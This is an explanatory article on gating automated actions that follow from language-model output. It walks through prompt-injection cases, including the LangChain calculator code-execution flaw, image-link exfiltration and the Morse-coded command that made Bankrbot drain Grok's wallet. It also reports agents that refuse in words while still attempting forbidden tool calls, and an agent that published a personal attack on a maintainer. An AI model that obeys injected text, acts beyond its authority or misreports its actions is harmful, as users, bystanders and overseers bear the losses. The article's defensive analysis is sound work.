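# Preventing automated systems from acting directly on AI model outputs

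## How a model's output becomes an action

A large language model produces text, which on its own changes nothing outside the conversation. Many organisations now feed that text to software that buys stock, closes support requests, changes a company's code or publishes articles, often before anyone has read the text. Preventing automated systems from acting directly on model output means putting a check between the text and the action.

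A *downstream system* is a program that receives and acts on a model's output, such as a trading engine or a publishing tool. The *handoff* is the point where the output passes to that program. The *proposed action* is the operation specified in the output, with its arguments ("sell, 50 shares, at the market price"), before the program carries it out. People usually call a model an *agent* when it can use downstream systems to carry out a task in several steps.

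Financial firms quickly adopted this arrangement. In *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, Chmiel (2026) counted at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live client accounts between January and June 2026.

### Four pipelines

The American broker Robinhood lets customers connect another company's agent to a dedicated account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside applications. A sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* has the agent buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2% in a day. The model then outputs orders, each with a ticker symbol, an amount and an order type. The broker's system reads each order and executes it, using cash in the account to buy the shares. If the customer has told the agent to act without approval, this happens without a confirmation step. Quartz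 (2026) reported that the customer gets a notification after each trade is executed.

A customer can cancel an order that is still waiting. Once it has filled, someone else owns the cash, and the only remedy is a second trade at the market price at that time. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested these connections with funded accounts. She reports that the broker Public warns customers that it cannot reverse executed transactions. At Interactive Brokers, withdrawing the agent's access does not cancel its pending orders, which can still fill.

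Interactive Brokers' standard connection stops one step earlier than Robinhood's. The model writes much the same instruction, but the instruction goes to a tab in the broker's own software, where the client reviews it and submits the order, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. Since October 2026, qualified clients can also let the agent submit orders. Whether the same model output is a draft or a trade therefore depends on how the connection is set up, not on the text.

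A ticket system is the software in which a company keeps its support requests and fault reports. The model outputs either a new ticket, with a title, a description and a severity level, or a change to an existing one, such as marking it resolved. The ticket system stores the change and then follows its own rules, which may mean emailing a customer or alerting the engineer on call. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a hypothetical case. A coding assistant told to file issues for anything that looks broken invents a vulnerability and files it as critical, and an engineer spends three hours on a fault that does not exist. The ticket is easy to delete, but the engineer's time is lost. A model can also wrongly close a real complaint. Anyone who notices can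 reopen it, but people rarely look at closed tickets.

In software development, the model outputs a patch (a set of lines to add and remove) and a request to merge it into the main version of the program. A merge queue runs the project's automated tests on the patched code and, if they pass, adds the patch to the main version. Another program may release the result to users within minutes. On paper, this pipeline is the easiest of the four to undo, because version-control software keeps every earlier state and a developer can restore yesterday's code with one command. But that command doesn't restore customer records that the patch deleted while it ran. A patch can also do harm before it is merged, because the tests run the new code. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* mentions models that invent the names of software packages, which can lead developers to download malware. A test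 server that installs such a package runs the attacker's code before anyone rejects the patch.

Publishing has the shortest path from output to action. The model writes an article or a social media post, a content management system or the social network's interface accepts it, and the public can read it. The publisher can take the page down but cannot recall the newsletter that went out with it or the copies on other sites.

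These pipelines also feed one another. For example, an invented fault becomes a ticket, a coding agent writes a patch for it, and the patch goes to the merge queue. In a *cascade* like this, one system's wrong action becomes the input that makes other systems act wrongly. Undoing it requires finding the first wrong action and every action that followed from it.

### Three forms of handoff

The crudest method is to send the downstream program free text and have it find the action. The program may search for an agreed phrase, or pass the whole string to an interpreter that runs it as code. Whoever writes the search has to guess how the model will word its output. A program that looks for the word "sell" may well sell when the model writes "I would not sell here".

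A *structured tool call* removes that guesswork. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a fixed set of arguments, and the model outputs the name of one tool with a value for each argument. Alpaca, a broker with a programming interface for trading, describes its server as translating a customer's plain-language prompt into structured requests of this kind. Because the proposed action is now a separate object, another program can inspect it before anything runs. But a well-formed call shows only that the format is right, for example that the quantity is a number and the ticker symbol is in the right field. Many tools are *permissive tools*, which carry out any well-formed request, even one that the operator's policy forbids.

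Other handoffs happen through a file or post that another system monitors. The model saves a document in a shared folder or replies to someone on a social network, and its developers consider the task finished. But a separate program checks that folder every few minutes and imports whatever it finds, or a bot reads the replies and carries out any command in them. The crypto bot Bankrbot made a transfer this way in response to a post by the chatbot Grok.

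Such channels are easy to overlook because nobody designed them to carry commands. The team that gave the model write access granted it permission to save text, which seemed harmless. The team that built the importer assumed that only colleagues could write to the folder. Neither team was careless, but the resulting action is not on any list of the model's tools. The importing program also usually lacks *provenance*, the record of where data or instructions came from. The file contains the instruction but does not show that a model wrote it or what the model had been reading at the time.

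A chat window can also turn a model's output into an action, much as a watched file can. Many applications display a model's answer as a formatted page, and if the answer contains a link to an image, the browser fetches the image without asking the user. The image's address can carry data, so a manipulated model can use this request to send a user's conversation to a stranger's server. The researcher Johann Rehberger wrote about this in mid-2023. NVIDIA's red team, which probes AI applications for weaknesses before release, reports that it still finds the flaw in applications whose developers thought they had only built a display.

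### The LangChain calculator

A 2023 flaw in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, shows the problem in a simple form, with one model passing its output to one program. The library's LLMMathChain component answered mathematical questions written in ordinary language, such as a request for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. The component put the question into a prompt, the model replied with a few lines of Python code, a Python interpreter ran them, and the user got a number. The code went directly from the model to the interpreter, which could do far more than arithmetic, such as read files.

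NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that the design relied on the assumption that a prompt about mathematics would produce only code about mathematics. But the user's question went into the same prompt as the component's instructions, so a user who typed an instruction instead of a question could get the model to write other code, which the interpreter would also run.

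The technique, called *prompt injection*, is to place text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The text can come from the user, as it did here, or indirectly from a web page or email that the model reads on the user's behalf. NVIDIA attributes the weakness to the prompt holding instructions and data in a single stream, and concludes that developers should treat everything a model produces as potentially hostile.

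Several parties found the LangChain flaw independently. The first public report reached the project on 30 January 2023, and two more followed in February. At the end of March, NVIDIA saw no immediate fix and requested a vulnerability number. The resulting entry in the public register of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), appeared on 5 April. The American cybersecurity agency CISA later added a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 to the record and noted no exploitation. In version 0.0.141, LangChain blocked the specific exploit NVIDIA had found. In September, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) listed a second flaw of the same severity that let an attacker make a later version run code through numexpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions.

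MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry on unvalidated AI output in a catalogue of software weaknesses, likens many such cases to second-order SQL injection. In that older attack, someone stores a fragment of database code in a harmless-looking place, such as a name field, and another program later runs it. On this view, the only new element is that the hostile text reaches the vulnerable program through a model. That seems right for LangChain, and it makes it harder to excuse that the mistake persists. NVIDIA's red team still counts running model output as code among its most serious and recurring findings. The comparison is less useful when a model goes wrong without an attacker's involvement, because there is no hostile text to find.

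### What OWASP's two categories leave out

Two entries in OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications concern how a model's output becomes an action. One is *improper output handling*, which OWASP defines as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. Its examples include output that goes straight into a system's command line, a database query or a web page. OWASP recommends that developers treat the model like any other user, encode its output for the place where it will be used, and keep values separate from commands in database queries.

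This advice would have caught the problem with the LangChain calculator, but it mostly covers malformed or hostile strings that the receiving program treats as code. An order to sell 5,000 shares when the customer meant 500 contains no such string, and encoding it still leaves a valid order for the wrong number. One of OWASP's scenarios does involve valid output. A user asks for a database query that deletes every table, and the model writes it correctly. Only the general advice to scrutinise output applies there, and it doesn't specify what to compare the query with.

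OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The causes it lists are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. In its example, an assistant summarises a user's email through a plug-in that can also send messages. A hostile email instructs the model to forward sensitive information from the inbox to the attacker, and the assistant does so, which would be impossible if the plug-in could only read messages.

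Removing unneeded permissions does not stop a trading agent from making wrong trades, because the agent needs permission to trade. OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, which helps with large mistakes but not small, frequent ones. Neither entry offers much protection against an action that is valid and permitted but wrong.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list, published in August, moves excessive agency up from sixth place to third and improper output handling down from fifth to tenth. It also widens the misinformation entry to cover cases where "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", as quoted by Invicti. OWASP compared a vote among practitioners with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list. Public databases are a poor guide to how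 often ordinary deployments go wrong, so the ranking deserves some caution, but it does suggest that practitioners have been underrating plain error. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the recommended remedies include grounding the output in authoritative sources and having the model verify claims before it acts. Both make wrong answers less likely, but they don't prevent the system from acting on those that remain.

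### Gates, filters and complete mediation

In OWASP's announcement of the new edition (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says security teams should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls around what it can "access, decide and do". A *content filter*, which passes or blocks text based on its content, is only partly such a control. Many products sold as guardrails are content filters. A *gate* is a check outside the model that allows, rejects or holds a proposed action. A content filter would pass the order for 5,000 shares because nothing in the text is objectionable, but a gate can check how many shares the customer owns.

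A *mediation layer* is the part of a system through which proposed actions must pass, and it consists of one or more gates. Ensuring that no action bypasses it is difficult. The computer security principle of *complete mediation*, which dates from 1975, requires a system to check every action every time and leave no route around the check. OWASP cites this principle and adds that the downstream system should authorise actions rather than rely on the model to decide what is allowed.

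The principle of complete mediation applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also weighs against any gate that saves time by reusing an earlier approval without checking that the permission is still valid. A gate on the order tool does not provide complete mediation if the agent can also save a file to the watched folder for the trading system to import.

A gate can break down, so its designers have to choose whether actions then go through (*fail-open*) or stop (*fail-closed*). Failing closed is the safer default against an attacker, but in a falling market it may block the sale that would have limited the customer's loss.

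## Checking text versus checking the action it causes

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent a stranger 3 billion tokens of DRB, a small cryptocurrency, from a wallet tied to Grok. Grok had decoded a message on the social network X and publicly posted the result, and Bankrbot treated that reply as a payment command. Each program did roughly what its developers had built it to do. A content filter might have stopped Grok's reply, or a gate the payment.

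### The transfer from Grok's wallet

Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing to the bot on X. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, every X account that interacts with the bot, including Grok's, automatically gets a wallet, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

Bankless' *The Bankr Boom* (2025) traces the money in Grok's wallet to an earlier episode. On 7 March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DRB, for DebtReliefBot, and the user created the token through Bankr. Grok's wallet then collected fees when people traded it. Later that day, another user manipulated Grok into handing over fees worth about 4 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network. In response, Bankr made its bot ignore Grok. In ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, the Bankr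 developer known as 0xDeployer said Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet". The wallet kept collecting fees, which passed $600,000 within a week.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the 2026 attack in four steps. Grok's wallet acquired a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a digital membership token that let the wallet do more within Bankr. The attacker then posted a message on X with a payment instruction hidden in Morse code. Grok replied publicly with the instruction in plain English, including the tag @bankrbot. Bankrbot read the reply, treated it as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

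Only the payment has a record that doesn't depend on anyone's account of events. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* locates it on Base, the public blockchain that Bankr used. Bankr has confirmed that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the instruction. The evidence for the Morse code comes from posts by people who discussed the attack at the time, because the original message is gone and CryptoSlate could not examine it. The role of the membership token is also less certain than most retellings suggest. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave it to Grok, but in CryptoSlate's reconstruction the attacker found it in the wallet. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

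The tokens were worth $155,000 to $200,000 at the time, according to CryptoSlate. The attacker moved them to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. Some reports described that 20% as an informal bug bounty, the reward a company pays to someone who reports a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group that disputed Bankr's version, called the incident theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. If that is right, the recovery depended more on the attacker's failure to hide his identity than on any safeguard.

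The block on Grok from 2025 would have prevented all this. 0xDeployer said that Bankr's programmers had not carried it over when they rewrote the agent. Such a rule is easy to lose in a rewrite because its absence goes unnoticed until somebody tries what it used to block. An automated test that sent a payment command from Grok's account and expected a refusal would have shown that the block was missing. Bankr has since restored a stricter version of the block and lets account owners switch off commands from X replies.

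### What each check takes as input

The difference between a filter and a gate is easiest to see when they are written as functions. A content filter *F* takes a text *t* and returns one of two verdicts:

*F*(*t*) ∈ {pass, block}

A gate *G* takes an operation *o*, its arguments *a*, the current state of the system *s* and the authority of the requester *r*:

*G*(*o*, *a*, *s*, *r*) ∈ {allow, reject, hold}

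For Grok's wallet, *o* was a transfer, and *a* was the token, the amount and the attacker's address. The state *s* would include the wallet's balance and what it had already paid out that day, and *r* would be what the requester was entitled to do with the wallet.

By these definitions, the filter *F* must give the same verdict on two requests with the same text, whoever sent them. It therefore cannot allow a payment for one account and refuse it for another if both use the same words. The gate *G* gives the same verdict on two very different texts if they lead to the same proposed action, in the same state and with the same authority. Flattery or Morse code in a request therefore doesn't change the verdict on the transfer it produces. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that in the Grok case, a check on the recipient and amount depends on the payment,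 regardless of how someone persuaded the agent.

Designers disagree on how many verdicts a gate needs. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents at the moment of execution, has three (permit, defer and deny) and rules out anything probabilistic. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has four because it separates requests that are waiting for a condition from those that need a further decision, for example by a person. Both designs block an action while it is on hold.

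An invented online shop, whose support assistant can change orders and pay refunds, shows how the two functions come apart.

| Case | The model's output | What happens if it goes through | Content filter | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, harmful effect | "Deliver order 1182 to 14 Mill Lane instead" | A laptop that a customer has paid for goes to a thief | Passes it | Holds it, because the customer has never used that address |
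| Alarming text, no effect | "I will now erase every customer record", in a chat reply with no tool call | A customer reads a strange sentence | May well block it | Has nothing to decide |
| Same text, two accounts | "Refund order 1182, $900" | The shop pays out $900 | Gives both accounts the same verdict | Allows it for a manager, rejects it for a trainee |

The gate catches the laptop only because somebody wrote a rule about new addresses. Without that rule, it would approve the change, as the filter did.

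The strange sentence in the chat is harmless only if no other program reads the chat for commands. Bankrbot read Grok's replies this way.

In the refund example, a vendor could reply that its filter also receives the user's role and the account balance. That product is a gate by the definition above, even if the vendor calls it a filter, and it should be judged by whether its decisions follow the permissions. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* by giving guardrails the same operation with and without valid permission. They found that many of the blocks came from failed reviews rather than correct refusals.

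Measuring how strongly outside text influenced the agent, as some guardrails do to detect prompt injection, does not help much. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested influence scorers built on two open models. When set to flag no harmless actions, they missed 75% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. An agent that pays an invoice is supposed to be influenced by the invoice, so strong influence is weak evidence of whether the user allowed the payment.

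### When the words and the action disagree

The text can also mislead because a model may write one thing and do another in the same turn. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counted how often models refused a harmful request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. With prompts that encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases it also attempted the call. A filter that checked only the chat text would have found a refusal in all 211 cases and missed the attempted calls. Some of these may have been exploratory calls made before the refusal, which matters for judging the model's intentions but much less for the owner of the database it queried.

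OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 several times, but other models show the same pattern. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which ran 2,304 prompts, found that the gap between refusals in chat and behaviour with tools reached 66% in some cases. In four of the five models examined, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Artificially restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five models.

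Training can sometimes make a model's actions match its words more closely. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on written refusals alone, without any tool calls. In three combinations of model and training recipe, there was evidence that the caution carried over to tool calls, and the models still made at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. Two other models stopped calling tools even for benign requests. An operator still cannot treat a written refusal as proof that the model took no action.

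Filtering also has limits that no amount of training will remove. *LLM Censorship* (2023) applies Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can reliably recognise every forbidden program in a model's output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering harmful prompts can be computationally intractable, and that in some natural settings filtering outputs is too. Both results are about the worst case. Most harmful text isn't that well hidden, and a filter that catches the ordinary kind is still useful.

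A gate avoids the problem only when the proposed action is simple. If the action is a transfer, the gate can check the recipient against a list. If it is "run this script", the gate has to work out what a program does by reading it, which is the same problem the filter has. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* gives an example from OpenAI. During training, an agent uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service because its collaborators could not open the local copy. A list of permitted recipients would block the upload, but the software described in the paper cannot yet extract the destination from arbitrary Python or shell code. This limitation is a good reason to give agents narrow tools with named arguments, even where one general tool would be more convenient.

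### Which checks would have stopped the transfer

Checking the requester's identity would not have been enough. The command came from Grok's account, which controlled the wallet, but the person behind the command was a stranger with no right to the money.

Computer scientists call this a *confused deputy*: a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it with a set *R* of pairs, each containing a party and a resource that party may use. An agent is a confused deputy if it acts when (agent, resource) is in *R* but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries, which are in a database that the assistant can access but the employee cannot. In the Grok case, (Grok, wallet) was in *R* but (stranger, wallet) was not, and Bankrbot effectively checked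 only the first pair.

Testing the right pair requires provenance, which tends to vanish at each handoff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows a request through a company to show how:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the messages contains text requesting a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read.
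4. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

The service can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that an email started the chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents built on language models are especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Bankrbot was better placed than most payment services because the conversation was public, so in principle it could have checked which post Grok was answering and who had written it.

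*AIRGuard* (2026), a design for a check between an agent and its tools, allows anything the agent reads to inform its work, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with side effects. Under this rule, Grok could still translate a Morse code message, but the translation would not authorise a payment.

Three cruder checks would have worked without any tracing. One is a list of permitted recipients, because a stranger's address would not have been on it. Bankr offers such a list but leaves it off by default, according to its undated support page *Protecting Your Account*. That default is reasonable for a customer who will read the settings. But Bankr said nobody at xAI, the company that makes Grok, administered Grok's wallet, and a wallet that nobody manages keeps its default settings.

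A spending limit would also have stopped the transfer. The same page gives a default limit of $500 per transaction and $500 per day, and at that rate draining the tokens would have taken between ten and thirteen months. All the tokens moved in one transfer, so evidently no such limit applied to Grok's wallet on 4 May. A limit must also cover the asset being sent. The payments company Circle caps how much an agent's wallet can move in USDC and EURC, two tokens tied to the dollar and the euro. A payment in DRB would not count towards that cap, so only Circle's separate rules on addresses could stop it.

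The remaining check is confirmation, and its value depends on who gives it. If Bankrbot had asked "Are you sure?" in the same thread, Grok would have answered, and a model that had just repeated a payment command might well have repeated a confirmation. CryptoSlate recommends letting the assistant prepare a draft that a different part of the wallet has to approve. This helps only if the approval request reaches a person, and Grok's wallet had no obvious person to ask.

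These checks are only as good as the information they use, so the membership token deserves more attention than the Morse code. If the reports are right, a stranger could expand what the wallet was allowed to do by sending it the token. In the notation above, the attacker could write to *r*. A recipient list has the same weakness if the agent can add names to it on command, because an attacker can first add his own. Bankr's list has a waiting period, presumably for this reason. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* goes further and has the agent's operator register the cap and the list in advance, so changing either requires registering a new promise.

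These checks also work when there is no attacker. The same paper describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, an amount of cryptocurrency worth about $320, and it sent its entire holding of some 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. Reports treated this as a mistake by the agent. A manipulation filter would have had to determine whether the stranger was manipulating the agent, while a cap on the amount would have stopped the payment either way.

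### The case for filtering the reply as well

xAI could still have done something useful. The attacker's message was obscure when it went into Grok but came out as plain English with a bot's name attached, so filtering Grok's output would have been much easier than filtering its input. CryptoSlate lists two such measures among the controls that would have changed the outcome: decoding and classifying obscured messages before Grok replies, and removing anything that resembles a command to a tool.

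The better argument for a filter is that xAI controls what Grok posts but not the bots that read those posts. Anyone can build another bot, perhaps with no spending limit. Filtering Grok's posts gives some protection to every bot that reads them, including those xAI doesn't know about. A filter may also catch thefts too small to trigger a limit, such as a request for $499 from an attacker who knows the cap is $500.

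However, the filter has to recognise commands to someone else's software, and these change whenever a developer adds a feature. It will also block some innocent replies. People often ask Grok to translate and quote things, and after the attack many of them presumably asked it about Bankrbot. A wrongly blocked reply does little harm, since the user only goes without a translation, so even an imperfect filter is worth running on Grok's replies. But Bankr should not have relied on one to protect anyone's money. Bankr's own system signed the transfer, and a check at that point covers every command, however it arrives.

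### When the text is the effect

In publishing, text and action are nearly the same thing. Once an article or an alert is public, people read it, and if it is false or cruel, the harm has already begun. Any serious gate on publishing therefore has to check the content. In the notation above, the operation is "publish" and the text is one of its arguments. Two cases show how much the other arguments still matter.

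An Apple AI feature condensed notifications from the apps on a user's phone. In December 2024 it sent some BBC readers a false summary saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that it also announced the winner of the world darts championship hours before the competition had begun. A filter for harmful language would have found little to flag, because these were ordinary news sentences. A program could have compared each summary with the original alert, but that requires judging meaning, and the program would get some comparisons wrong too.

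A gate could have made a simpler check, on whose name each alert would appear under. The false alerts seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps, with the BBC's logo beside a claim that no BBC journalist had made. Requiring a publisher's agreement before Apple reworded its headlines would have let the organisations whose reputations were at stake decide whether to take the risk, though it would not have made the summaries more accurate.

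The BBC, which could not switch off Apple's AI-generated news summaries itself, complained about them in December, according to BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple responded in January by promising an update that would make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, it disabled the summaries for all news and entertainment apps that same month. This is a gate rule, because it rejects the operation for a whole category of apps regardless of how any particular summary is worded. For the remaining apps, Apple put the summaries in italics, warned that they might contain errors and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

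The second case involved an agent with its own accounts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the project, closed the pull request. Willison (2026) recounts that the account replied with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long, and Shambaugh says it contained obvious factual errors.

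The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up, according to a statement reproduced in Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). They had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, and when it reported comments from other developers, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The case for a gate is much the same in all three scenarios, because in each the post was published without an independent check.

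A content filter might have caught this post, since it was a long personal attack on a named man. But a filter might not distinguish such an attack from a fair complaint about a maintainer. That judgment requires an editor who knows what happened in the dispute.

The operator had carefully isolated the agent on a virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. Nothing comparable protected the people the agent wrote about, which is common when the person who sets up the gate isn't the one who could be hurt.

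A limit on the number of posts would have helped only slightly, because the first post did the damage. A delay looks more promising. Shambaugh found from the account's activity records that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. A one-day hold on any post naming a private individual would have given someone time to read it. But this operator would probably have responded to a request for approval by telling the agent again not to ask. The rule therefore also needs a default for posts that nobody reviews, and the sensible default for an attack on a named person is to leave it unpublished.

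A retraction is the hardest thing to arrange after publication. While covering the story, the technology site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised under his own name. Readers knew whom to blame, and the editors had the power and a reason to withdraw the article. The agent also apologised, in another blog post, but left the attack online. Its operator kept it running for six days after the attack before coming forward. A gate can make retraction possible in advance by blocking posts from an account unless a named person has agreed to answer for them and can take them down.

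## Rules that test a proposed action before it runs

An airline customer's right to cancel a ticket depends mostly on facts in the booking record, such as the cabin and the date of purchase. A program can check those facts without judging anyone's words, so cancellations are a good example of what a gate with fixed rules can do. Much of the research uses *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test in which an AI agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline is fictional, but the agent's tools change a database, which a scoring program compares with the correct one at the end.

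### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel an economy ticket that she bought nine days ago without insurance. The agent outputs a call to the cancellation tool with her reservation number. A gate then handles the call as follows:

1. It intercepts the call and looks up the reservation in the airline's database.
2. It checks whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip. If she has, it rejects the call.
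3. It looks for one of four grounds for cancellation: she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, she is travelling in business class, or she has insurance that covers her reason.
4. If at least one ground applies, the gate passes the call to the tool unchanged. If none applies, the tool never runs, and the agent receives the reason for the rejection in place of the tool's result.

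*Think Before You Act* (2026), which turns the benchmark's airline policy into checks of this kind, combines the same four grounds. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule is:

allow ⇔ ¬*flown* ∧ (*booked within 24 h* ∨ *cancelled by airline* ∨ *business* ∨ (*insured* ∧ *reason covered*))

For this customer, everything inside the outer brackets is false, so the gate rejects the call. The agent can then explain the refusal to her or look for an action the policy allows.

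In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates like this one as short Python functions. Each takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject". They are simpler than the gate *G* defined earlier because they don't check who is making the request and cannot put a call on hold. They never use a model, so the same call on the same record always gets the same verdict.

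This makes them hard to bypass by persuasion. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the customer gives a false time to try to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

### Why the errors stay hidden

The airline's cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. The agent's policy in *τ-bench* (2024), the earlier version of the test, includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", where "these" means the cancellation rules. An agent that overlooks a rule therefore gets no error message. It correctly tells the customer that the cancellation went through, and the transcript appears to show good service.

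Reddy and colleagues use the term *silent wrong state* for a run that ends with a wrong database and no error from any tool. Such runs made up 78% of the failures in their tests with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Running the agent again is a poor remedy because the operator can't tell which runs need repeating.

The benchmark's online shop has stricter tools. Its cancellation tool cancels an order only if the order is still pending and the reason is valid; otherwise it returns an error and changes nothing. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight of the shop's tasks as a control, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs. The drop could be chance, though much of it came from a bug in a gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. Because even a redundant check can do harm, the best place for a rule is usually inside the tool, if the operator owns it.

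A tool can only enforce rules it has the information to test. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that 30.8% of the changes an unguarded agent made in the shop broke the policy. The size of the improvement they measured depended partly on how strictly they read the requirement that customers confirm each change. The order database records whether an order is pending, but not whether the customer confirmed the change.

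### The airline experiment

The four gates in the main experiment covered cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers (which the policy forbids), and changes to records that the agent had not read. Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks with and without the gates. Another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1, played the customer.

| Agent | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
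|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for gpt-4o-mini was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2), and the repetition came within 0.1 points of it, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the repetition used the same 50 tasks, so it cannot show whether the gates would do as well on tasks their authors had not seen. The result for gpt-5.2 is weaker evidence because nobody has repeated it and its interval starts at 0.4 points.

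As expected, the gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts from 8.0% to 26.0%. An airline may care more about consistency than about the average success rate, since two customers with identical bookings expect the same answer.

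Rejecting a forbidden action protects the database but doesn't resolve the customer's request. In one task, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly proposed actions that the gate rejected instead of finding a permitted alternative, and it failed all five times. An operator therefore has to decide what happens after repeated rejections, such as transferring the customer to a person.

Neither model is current, and newer results suggest that the benefit depends on how often an agent breaks the rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built a separate gate from the same airline policy. It raised the success rate of an agent with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to one with 35 billion, which rarely violated the policy. In *Think Before You Act*, a gate sent back only 0.08 proposals per run from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and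 0.03 from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Even at the lower rate, an airline with 10,000 requests a day would have about 300 proposals sent back, which is enough to justify keeping a rule that takes microseconds to run.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from blocking, because the agent also receives a message describing what is wrong, and Reddy and colleagues did not separate the two effects. *Think Before You Act* also tested a system that sent every proposed change back once for reconsideration, without checking it. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success stayed at 50.0%, so that model evidently needed its changes to be checked. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the request to reconsider helped as much as the full gate did. For some agents, then, much of the apparent benefit of enforcement may come from being asked to reconsider.

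### How often the gates were right

Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate's *precision*, the share of its rejections that were correct. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the rejected call.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
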